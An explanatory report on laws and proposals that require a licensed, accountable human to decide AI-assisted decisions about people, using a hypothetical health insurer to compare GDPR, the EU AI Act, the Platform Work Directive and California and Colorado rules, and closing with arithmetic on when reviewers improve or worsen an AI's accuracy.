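# Requiring a Human to Decide and Answer for AI-Assisted Decisions: Duties, Licences and Red-Team Tests

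## The proposal and the reasons for it

Companies and public agencies increasingly use AI systems to recommend decisions about people, such as whether to pay for an operation, whom to interview for a job, or which suspects to release. Legislators often respond by requiring a human to make the decision and answer for it. The fullest version of this proposal has four rules for high-stakes work. A named person must decide each case after seeing the AI system's output. That person is responsible for the outcome. Nobody may do the job without a licence, which an authority grants on proof of competence and can withdraw. Finally, the people and the software must together pass red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make the process fail to find its weaknesses early.

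No bill or paper appears to combine all four parts of the proposal, so anyone judging it has to piece it together from separate sources. Many laws require a person to be involved, and the EU's AI Act contains one version of this duty. Licensing comes from professions such as medicine and aviation, and red-teaming comes from the military and computer security.

### An insurer with 10,000 claims a month

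A hypothetical health insurer uses an AI system that reads 10,000 claims a month and recommends approving or denying each one. The system is right on 95 percent of them, so it makes 500 wrong recommendations a month, and some of these recommend denying treatment that the policy covers. Regulators call the insurer the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The provider is the company that developed and sold the system.

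Now the insurer adds reviewers, who must decide each claim after seeing the AI's recommendation, and pays them $60 an hour. A careful reviewer takes 10 minutes per claim, corrects 70 percent of the wrong recommendations (her catch rate) and wrongly changes 3 percent of the correct ones (her false-override rate). Reviewing the month's claims takes about 1,667 hours and costs $100,000. Careful review corrects 350 of the 500 errors but creates 285 new ones among the 9,500 correct recommendations, so the insurer makes 435 wrong decisions instead of 500. At a false-override rate of about 3.7 percent, reviewers would create as many errors as they corrected.

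A reviewer who skims catches only 20 percent of the errors, or 100. If she also leaves every correct recommendation alone, 400 wrong decisions remain, which is fewer than her careful colleague leaves. But these totals don't reflect how serious each error is. A patient who goes without a cancer drug loses more than an insurer that overpays for physiotherapy, so the careful reviewer may still be the better choice if most of the 350 errors she catches would have denied patients treatment they needed.

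Each of the four rules acts on a different point in this process. The decision rule stops a denial from going out until the reviewer has made up her mind. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026), an overview of American bills, describes a similar law that Washington State passed this year, which will require a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. The responsibility rule puts the reviewer's name on the file, so that she answers to a court, an employer or a professional board if a bad denial harms someone. This is meant to give her a reason to read the record. Under the licensing rule, training and an examination should raise the 70 percent rate and lower the 3 percent rate, and the threat of losing her licence should discourage skimming.

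The proposal includes testing because a careful reviewer and one who skims both sign every file, so their records look the same. To tell them apart, the insurer or a regulator can plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real claims and count how many each reviewer finds, as well as how many sound recommendations she wrongly changes. It is unclear whether regulators will go that far. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible methods ranging from simple checklists to far more expensive ones.

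### In the loop and on the loop

For the purposes of the decision rule, a human is "in the loop" when an AI output takes effect only after a person acts on it. A human "on the loop" supervises a process that runs by itself. At the insurer, this would mean that denials go out automatically while a supervisor watches a dashboard and can halt or reverse them. If the supervisor did nothing, the patient would get a refusal, whereas with a human in the loop the claim would stay pending until someone acted.

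Usage of "in the loop" varies, though, which matters for anyone reading a statute. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, apply the term to anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision, including a person who could intervene but only watches and one who approves everything unread. They define it this broadly because lawmakers often put people into automated processes without checking that they can do anything useful there. Khan worries about a less noticeable shift, in which a business reassures the public that there is a human somewhere in the process while pushing its workers towards monitoring an automated flow.

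Monitoring an AI from outside individual decisions can reveal problems that a case reviewer misses. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient, the system designer who looks for declining performance across many patients, and the compliance officer who can order retraining. The insurer's reviewer, like the radiologist, only corrects individual cases. If the AI refuses one type of back surgery too often, she may correct several of these refusals without seeing the pattern. Some systems also run too fast for anyone to supervise in real time. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of a car's fuel injection, whose limits engineers have to fix in advance.

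Insurance claims are slow enough for a human to review, but reviewers may not stay attentive. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence speaks against it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that this bias grows with the machine's reliability, since it is rational to look elsewhere when a system is nearly always right. If nothing bad happens for a while, people develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". The insurer's reviewers may be tempted to agree with every recommendation, since doing so saves time and is right 95 percent of the time. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* adds vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to spot anomalies when their task is passive monitoring.

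Rubber-stamping means approving AI outputs without examining them. Meaningful review requires someone with the authority, information, competence and time to reach a different result. Automation bias is one cause of rubber-stamping, but an attentive reviewer may also do it if her employer allows her only 30 seconds per claim. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), also attributes it to operators' fear of what will happen to them if they override a system that turns out to have been right. The briefing borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people formally make but a system in effect determines. Its example is Durham's police force in England, which in 2017 began using a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody but frequently followed the score. The EDPS advises deployers to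 treat a system as if it were running on its own when operators rely this heavily on its recommendations.

### What the person is there to do

Htin's intuitive case for requiring a human is that if a machine errs, someone should be there to step in, correct the course and absorb the responsibility. These are several different jobs. Crootof and colleagues list nine that a human might do, and argue that legislators rarely make clear which ones they want done.

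The obvious reason to require a human decision is to correct errors. These include mistakes of fact, bias, and recommendations that suit most people but fail in a particular case, such as a surgical risk estimate that assumes transfusions when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness. Crootof and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MIDAS accuse people of fraud and begin garnishing their wages with no human involved. A later audit found that 93 percent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a person had reviewed. That difference is large, even allowing that the reviewed cases may have differed from the others, but 44 percent is still an appalling error rate for accusations of fraud.

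The human's second job is to justify the decision. Someone who is refused an operation wants a reason, partly to know whether to contest the refusal, and many AI systems cannot give a satisfying one. The dignity argument goes further. On this view, letting software decide something important about a person treats her as a bundle of data. The strong form of the argument is that human involvement is valuable in itself. The weaker form, which Crootof and colleagues find easier to accept, is that human involvement is valuable for what it makes possible, such as someone listening to the patient's own account.

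The human may also be there to bear liability. This is reasonable when the reviewer has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. When she has none of these she is a "liability sponge", a phrase Crootof and colleagues take from Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang for a person who is blamed for outcomes she could not affect. Sometimes the purpose is just to slow things down. For example, a regulator who dislikes high-frequency trading could require human approval of each trade. The other purposes on the list are taking over when a system breaks down, serving as proof that something has been done, keeping a person employed, and helping users deal with the software.

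These jobs have different requirements. To correct an error, a reviewer must be able to change the result. To justify a decision, she needs insight into how the system reached it, but no power over it. A liability sponge only has to be present. For example, a rule that a licensed physician must sign every denial immediately establishes who is liable. It also slows the process a little, but it corrects nothing if the physician has 30 seconds and no access to the medical record. If the legislature then required the physician to explain each denial to the patient, the patient would get an explanation, possibly a good one, but still nobody would have the power to reverse the denial.

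The jobs given to the human can also conflict. A legislature might keep a person in the process for the sake of dignity and accept some loss of accuracy, which is defensible if the legislature is open about it. Crootof and colleagues are more suspicious of professions that defend their employment by claiming to catch errors. If accuracy is the aim, a better algorithm might achieve it more cheaply, and the claim about catching errors keeps that option from being considered.

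They attribute many badly designed rules to what they call the MABA-MABA trap, the assumption that adding a human to a machine yields the strengths of both. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Their example is Tesla's Autopilot. The American road-safety regulator found sixteen crashes in which the software had given up control less than a second before impact. A human was formally in charge each time, which might matter a good deal in a lawsuit but could not protect the people in the car.

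### Four conditions for effective oversight

Ben Green surveyed 41 policy documents and found frequent calls for human discretion, but Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists, thought that nobody had properly said when oversight counts as effective. They propose that an overseer whose job is to prevent harm must meet four conditions.

- **Causal power.** She can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not qualify, and neither does an override that the organisation ignores by default.
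- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about her situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. She need not know everything.
- **Self-control.** She can choose any of the courses open to her and carry it through. Exhaustion can defeat this condition, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, while giving other legitimate interests their due.

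All four conditions can fail at the insurer. A reviewer may lack the authority to reverse a denial, see the recommendation but not the medical record, be too tired to think clearly by her sixtieth claim of the day, or receive a bonus for denials. The last failure is hard to prevent through design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs, acknowledges that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests or ill intentions from overseeing badly, though more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

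Sterz and colleagues observe that the first three conditions are also what philosophers usually require for moral responsibility. They therefore equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They warn against reading this as a definition of legal responsibility, but it still raises a problem for the package, because a statute that makes a reviewer liable cannot make her morally responsible for a denial she had no power to change or no means of understanding. People in that position seem to sense this. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than participants who had one. Gaube and colleagues consider responsibility without agency the most serious failure, since it creates an illusion that someone is in control.

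Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list because they regard it as something that makes the conditions easier to meet. A competent overseer is more likely to know what she needs to know and to use her power well. On this view, a licence certifies something helpful but not sufficient, since a licensed physician with 30 seconds per claim still fails the second condition.

Accountability can help or hinder a reviewer. She may stay alert if she expects to have to explain herself. But if she has to file a report each time she overrides the AI, and not when she agrees with it, she may accept a recommendation she doubts because she cannot put her doubt into words. The four conditions are more useful for explaining why an arrangement fails than for certifying that one works. Effectiveness is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough.

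### Schulman's leash

The strictest version of the decision rule comes from *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Schulman, 2023), a short talk by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who introduced it as a preliminary idea and "deeply flawed". Schulman worried that even if engineers build AI systems that do what people intend, competition would still push companies, and perhaps armies and governments, to hand these systems more and more decisions, because they work faster than people and are easier to manage. Others have since developed this into a broader argument about the gradual loss of human influence.

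His remedy is a "leash" that the AI system enforces on itself. Before any consequential action, such as a sufficiently large transaction or the dismissal of an employee, the system must ask a human for approval. The person has to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "okay", so the system may first have to teach them the background and may even quiz them on it. At the insurer, the software would stop before refusing an expensive operation, lay out the evidence, and ask the reviewer which clause of the policy the refusal relies on and what the patient would do without the surgery.

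The quiz is a direct attempt to give reviewers epistemic access, and it would make blind approval much harder. Schulman did not discuss one weakness: the system that recommends the denial also teaches the lesson and writes the questions. A reviewer could therefore master the system's argument and pass without seeing the evidence against the denial.

Schulman thought work on the leash could begin at once as a security feature, because an assistant that asks before it spends money or gives a password to another site offers some protection against phishing. But he expected constant pressure to drop the approval step, since it slows everything down. He thought a more serious drawback was that, once regulators got involved, every trade would lobby them to keep AI out of its work, much as a union had kept conductors on New York's subway trains.

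In a 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put it to Schulman that a firm that keeps people in its important decisions moves only as fast as those people, so a rival without them will overtake it. Schulman agreed that regulation would then have to forbid companies with no humans in the loop, and that either every country or every model provider would have to accept the requirement. He also doubted that the rival would be better in every respect, since a company run by AI might do well most of the time but occasionally malfunction on a large scale. He suggested that making people accountable for various liabilities might change the incentives a bit. Patel also objected that somebody would have to define which processes are important enough to need a human, and then check that every company had one in those processes.

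## What the law counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing". The right covers only decisions that have legal effects for them or affect them about as seriously. The regulation gives the example of software that refuses an online loan application with no human involvement. Companies may still automate such decisions when a contract makes it necessary, when a law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Even then, they generally have to let the person obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the result.

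Article 22 restricts decisions that no human takes part in, but it doesn't require human review. A company can therefore escape the restriction by adding a reviewer. How far the restriction reaches depends largely on how much the reviewer has to do before a decision stops being "solely" automated.

In guidelines finalised in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Someone who routinely applies a machine-made profile without any real influence on the result doesn't count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. These guidelines don't bind courts, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said a team in Kraków had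 looked at the cases, but the court thought the team's role was little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as solely automated.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. The agency gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The judges also worried that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency wouldn't have to explain one if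 only the lender counted as making a decision.

The judgment makes it harder for two companies to split a decision so that neither answers for the automated part. But the court didn't specify what counts as "strongly", and a bank might follow a score nearly every time simply because it is nearly always right.

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Parliament didn't define "meaningful", though the test must take into account how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can decide by regulation which kinds of involvement are meaningful, so a future government could approve minimal review without passing another Act. Companies may also now make most significant decisions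 by software alone if they inform the person and let her obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, so they would still apply to a British insurer's medical claims.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats oversight partly as a feature of the product. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

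Article 14 permits a human on the loop as well as one in the loop, so it doesn't require a human to decide each case. A supervisor who watches a dashboard and can press a stop button could satisfy it. The duty about automation bias is also weaker than it sounds. A reviewer who knows about the bias and still agrees with every output would satisfy its literal wording.

The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each of them, like the insurer's careful reviewer, catches 70 percent of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, only 9 percent of false matches would get past both, compared with 30 percent for one person. But they are looking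 at the same photographs, and if the second person can see that a colleague has already signed, the figure may be close to 30 percent. EU or national lawmakers can also drop the requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work, where it would matter most, if they consider two checks disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and assessing claims for public benefits. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027.

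The list also has gaps. For life and health insurance, it covers only assessing customers' risk and pricing their policies. On that wording, a private insurer could use software to recommend which claims to refuse without the software counting as high-risk. A listed use can also avoid that classification if the system does only preparatory work and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people.

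### Workers on delivery and taxi apps

The EU's Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, covers people who get their work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. It requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Unlike the GDPR, the directive has no exception for workers who consent to automation.

The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline these overseers for doing their job. This addresses the fear, described by the EDPS, that an operator will suffer for overriding a system that turns out to have been right. A worker who loses her account is entitled to written reasons and can request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

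The directive does not define what makes a decision human. If an employee confirms 200 deactivations in one morning, the platform will say that a human made each decision. A court could rule as the Amsterdam judges did, but only if the drivers brought a case.

Drivers in most of the EU can't yet rely on the directive. Directives bind governments, which have to write them into national law, and a driver generally can't enforce one directly against a private company. The deadline was 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), which relays reporting by EUobserver. A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) counted eight governments, including Germany's, that hadn't even published a draft. The European Commission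 can take late governments to court, and in 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive on whistle-blowers. Europinione quotes Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute, who doesn't find the delays especially surprising or dramatic. She worries more that some countries will use the new legislation to weaken workers' existing protections.

### California

California has taken three different approaches. Under its privacy regulations, as under Article 22, human review can exempt a system. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, hiring and healthcare. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without "human involvement". To count as involved,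 a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

This is a better definition than the single word "solely", since a reviewer who skims fails the second part. But the business itself first judges whether its reviewers meet the definition. If it decides they do, these regulations don't require it to notify people, explain the output or let them opt out, so the people affected may never learn there was anything to challenge. Businesses have to comply from 1 January 2027.

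California adopted something closer to a duty for discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. National Law Review (2026) reports that employers who "primarily rely" on such a system must also direct a human to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it primarily relied on the system and that a human corroborated the output.

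Suppose the insurer scores its own reviewers by the number of claims they close per hour, and the software recommends dismissing the slowest one. A manager who reads her files might discover that she handles the most complicated cases. But the statute lets him corroborate the decision with either the data that produced the score or other relevant information, such as personnel files, work samples and interviews. If he checks only the hourly counts, he will find that she is the slowest. Crowell & Moring's *California's "No Robo Bosses Act" Is Now Law* (2026) advises employers that rubber-stamping won't satisfy the law, and courts may well agree. Checking a score against its own inputs is more than rubber-stamping, though, and it would still miss the difficulty of her cases.

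The third approach, which would bind the insurer in California, specifies who must decide. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must also have reviewed the patient's medical history, as Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised* explains. The law has been in effect since 1 January 2025. Approvals don't need a clinician, which makes sense if the main worry is that patients will go without treatment.

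Other states are adopting similar limits. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) includes an Alabama law that bars AI from making coverage decisions alone. Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Before the bill passed, an analysis for the Colorado General Assembly described its central requirement as "independent approval by a health care professional" before an insurer denies or delays care based on an AI output.

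### Colorado's broader law

Colorado also has a general law on automated decisions. The legislature passed a sweeping version in 2024 that never took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential public services.

Colorado's law applies whenever a system's output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or recommending a result. Human review doesn't take the system outside the law, which Mondaq's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) identifies as a difference from California. A software ranking may still influence a manager who thinks carefully about it before she promotes someone.

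Once Colorado's law applies, a company must tell people that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role. That person can then have factual errors in their data corrected and request "meaningful human review" of the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". So Colorado doesn't require a human to make the original decision, and a human may become involved only after the company has sent the refusal.

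Its definition of that review is unusually detailed, though. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and training in how to review it. She must consider the available, relevant primary evidence, which for a loan might include payslips and bank statements. She must also have enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors that produced the output. She must not "default to the system output". Most of these requirements match the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. The ban on defaulting is more ambitious because it concerns how the reviewer thinks.

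On 19 November 2026, the state's Department of Law adopted rules to implement the law, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), but they weren't yet final at the end of the month. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the Attorney General still has to give a formal opinion, and the department then has to file the rules with the Secretary of State. The rules become final 20 days after publication. Enforcement could take longer because Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law in federal court and has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction. If it does, the Attorney General can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court decides on the request.

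Colorado's October draft rules require human reviewers to understand the subject and consider the person's individual circumstances, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The company may not steer reviewers towards a result or retaliate against them, and they can't use another automated decision system to do the review. An August draft also called for a reviewer who hadn't made the original decision, where feasible. According to Duane Morris (2026), that draft required companies to keep timestamps of each review and a written justification for the result. The timestamps could show that a reviewer had closed a case in 30 seconds.

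Businesses consider parts of this unworkable. The Department of Law has tried to reassure them by promising to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adapt. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that the promise doesn't bind future enforcers or define its key words. He wants at least twelve months before the obligations begin. People who receive automated refusals also have reason to dislike the promise, because the law gives them no new right to sue and they depend on the Attorney General to act.

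The law has large exemptions. It leaves out most decisions by organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy statute, and treats insurers subject to a separate Colorado statute on algorithms as already compliant. It lists essential government services among the areas it covers, but the Department of Law has said that it doesn't apply to state and local governments.

### Human judgement in weapons

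The American rule on the use of force is looser than many of these civilian rules. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require anyone to approve each strike. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that judgement need not mean manual control. A commander who chooses when and where to release a weapon, and for what purpose, might therefore satisfy the directive even if software selects the individual targets. Most of the scrutiny comes earlier, because senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The Deputy Secretary can waive this review for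 urgent military need, and some defensive systems, such as those that intercept incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, are exempt.

### The civilian tests compared

The table below leaves out review time because none of these laws sets a minimum. Their deadlines are maximums, such as the two weeks in the Platform Work Directive and the 45 days for a review in Colorado's October draft, so they push reviewers to work faster. An employer who allows 30 seconds per case could therefore fail the test only on another ground, most likely the duty to consider the evidence.

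| Rule | What the person's presence does | Authority | Information | Competence | Independent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Takes the decision outside the restriction | Can change the decision | All relevant data | Competent to change the decision | No |
| UK Act of 2025 | Takes the decision outside the safeguards, if "meaningful" | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | No |
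| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Meets a duty to oversee the system | Can override or stop the system | System's abilities and limits; how to read its output | Competence and training | Two separate checks, for remote biometric matches only |
| Platform Work Directive | Meets a duty to have a human take the decision | Overseers can override the system | Undefined for the decision-maker | Competence and training for overseers | No |
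| California privacy regulations | Takes the system outside the regulations | Can make or change the decision | Output and other relevant information | Knows how to interpret and use the output | No |
| California SB 947 | Meets a duty to corroborate, if the employer "primarily relies" on the system | Employer can't use an output she rejects | Data behind the output, or other evidence | Undefined | Yes, but the same data may suffice |
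| California SB 1120 | Makes a denial of care lawful | Makes the decision | Patient's medical history | Licence and relevant clinical competence | No separate check |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Gives the affected person a second look on request | Can approve, modify or override | Primary evidence; the system's purpose, limits and main factors | Trained to review | Must not default to the output |

Under the GDPR, the UK Act and California's privacy regulations, companies have a motive to exaggerate what their reviewers do. The motive is weaker in Colorado, because having a reviewer doesn't automatically free a company from its duties. SB 1120 has the clearest competence requirement, because a regulator can look up a licence in a register far more easily than it can find out whether somebody thought about a case.

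### The insurer under California's and Colorado's tests

California's privacy test and Colorado's "materially influences" test can lead to opposite conclusions about the same reviewer. Neither law would govern most of the insurer's claims, because of Colorado's exemptions and because California's list doesn't include insurance, but the example shows how the definitions differ.

The careful reviewer spends 10 minutes on each claim. She understands the recommendation, reads the medical record and can reverse the result, so she passes all three parts of California's test. The regulations then don't apply to the system, and the insurer owes nothing under them to its patients, including those affected by the 435 wrong decisions that remain after her review.

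Colorado's test starts from the output's effect on the decision. Under the October draft, the state presumes material influence if the decision-maker looked at a recommendation and her decision matches it. In 10,000 claims, the careful reviewer changes 635 recommendations, 350 of them rightly and 285 wrongly. Her other 9,365 decisions match the software's recommendations, so the presumption applies to them. If the insurer can't rebut it, every patient with a denial among those 9,365 claims gets an explanation and can ask for a review.

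The insurer could try to rebut the presumption by showing that its reviewer independently analysed substantial primary evidence and had the expertise and authority to decide otherwise. Much the same facts would exempt it in California. If the reviewer was careful, the main difference is that a Californian insurer could treat itself as exempt until someone objected, whereas the law would apply to a Colorado insurer until it proved its case.

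A reviewer who skims changes only 100 recommendations, and her other 9,900 decisions match the software's. In Colorado the presumption covers all 9,900, and the insurer would struggle to show independent analysis. She should also fail California's test, because she doesn't analyse anything. But her signature looks the same as her careful colleague's, and the insurer has little reason to investigate.

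### Loopholes and attempts to close them

In Colorado, a reviewer's signature alone doesn't take a system outside the law, so a company gains little by paying someone to sign without reviewing. But some honest companies will have to prove that their tools didn't influence a decision. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) gives an example from the October draft, in which the state presumes that a tool that scores candidates for promotion influences the choice, even if the manager also interviews everyone and reads their files.

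Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some participants at a late October hearing argued that the state should look at whether a company relied on the output, since a person and a machine can reach the same answer separately. If the insurer's software is right 95 percent of the time, a reviewer is right 97 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 92 percent of claims even if she ignores the software, so agreement is weak evidence that she followed it. The presumption is still a reasonable starting point, because the company, unlike the person it refused, holds the records that could settle the matter.

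Tools that make no recommendations are harder to regulate. Colorado's law excludes software used solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review. Suppose the insurer replaces its recommendations with a one-page AI summary of each patient's record. One summary omits that the patient has already tried physiotherapy, and the reviewer refuses her operation because the policy requires physiotherapy first. The software has in effect decided the case, yet the insurer can argue that it produced no score, recommendation or prediction. The October draft even lets such tools assist the person who reviews a refusal. That person might read the same summary and make the same mistake, unless they fulfil their duty to consider primary evidence by opening the record.

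In California, the duty to corroborate a dismissal depends on whether the employer "primarily relies" on the system, a phrase SB 947 doesn't define. An employer could read a worker's score, glance at her file and claim that the file was the main reason. The legislature partly addressed this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the law. Crowell & Moring expect the phrase to be the main dispute in early lawsuits, and they advise employers to keep records showing that human judgment was the real basis for each decision. Employers who follow that advice may review decisions more carefully, or may only improve their records. Legislators could avoid the dispute by requiring corroboration whenever the decision-maker saw the system's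 output, but employers would then have to check many decisions that the output hardly affected.

Colorado's phrase "commercially reasonable" creates a different problem, because it lets a company refuse a review that costs too much. A careful review at the insurer costs $10, which is trivial compared with the price of an operation but is a quarter of a disputed $40 bill. Under the adopted rules, a company must give specific evidence for refusing, according to National Law Review, and the relevant factors include the potential harm, the cost and the availability of qualified staff. The October draft also presumed that review was reasonable if a decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need such as food, shelter or required medical care. That presumption would help in the gravest cases but would do less for someone whom software wrongly rejected for an ordinary job. A company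 that had never hired qualified reviewers could cite their absence as a reason not to offer that applicant a review.

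## How well reviewers catch an AI's mistakes

A reviewer improves an AI system's decisions when she corrects its mistakes, and worsens them when she changes outputs that were right. Call the share of outputs that the system gets right *a*, the reviewer's catch rate *h* and her false-override rate *f*. After she has reviewed everything, the share of correct decisions is:

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

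The first term covers the correct outputs she leaves alone, and the second covers the wrong ones she corrects. Without her, the share would be *a*. So review helps only if she corrects more errors than she creates, that is, if (1 − *a*)*h* is larger than *af*.

At the insurer, the careful reviewer raises accuracy only from 95 to 95.65 percent. Because she wrongly overrides 3 percent of the AI's correct decisions, she has to catch 57 percent of its mistakes just to keep accuracy at 95 percent.

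Now suppose the insurer buys better software that is right on 99 percent of claims. That leaves only 100 errors in 10,000 claims, but a reviewer who wrongly changes 3 percent of the correct recommendations creates 297 new ones. Even if she caught all 100, the insurer would make almost three times as many wrong decisions as it would by always following the software.

| Share of outputs the AI gets right | Break-even catch rate if the reviewer wrongly changes 1% of correct outputs | Break-even catch rate if she wrongly changes 3% |
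|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 12% |
| 90% | 9% | 27% |
| 95% | 19% | 57% |
| 97% | 32% | 97% |
| 99% | 99% | Impossible |

The formula assumes that a reviewer who rejects a wrong output replaces it with the right one. That assumption is safe when the only choices are to approve or deny, but less safe when a doctor must choose among ten possible diagnoses.

The table also doesn't account for the reviewer's behaviour, which probably changes as the software improves. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer whose software rarely errs is also searching for something rare, so she may miss a larger share of the errors. She may also make fewer false overrides, because she no longer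 expects to find errors.

It is hard for an expert to protect against an AI's mistakes using only her own judgement. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by psychologists and other researchers for general readers, illustrates this with a fictional hospital tool called DocBot, which diagnoses 90 percent of patients correctly, while the doctors manage 80 percent. If the doctors replaced every DocBot diagnosis with their own, accuracy would fall to 80 percent. To improve on DocBot's results, they have to know which of its answers to distrust, even though they are worse than DocBot at diagnosis.

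### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse this problem with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. A reviewer reads a claim and judges how likely the AI's recommendation is to be wrong. Her judgement is noisy, since a correct denial may look suspicious because a doctor wrote confusing notes, and a wrong one may look routine. She objects when her suspicion passes some threshold.

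A reviewer's results depend on both her sensitivity and her response bias. Sensitivity is how well her suspicions distinguish wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily she objects at a given level of suspicion. A nervous reviewer and a relaxed one might be equally good at recognising errors, but the nervous one would catch more of them and also object to more outputs that are correct.

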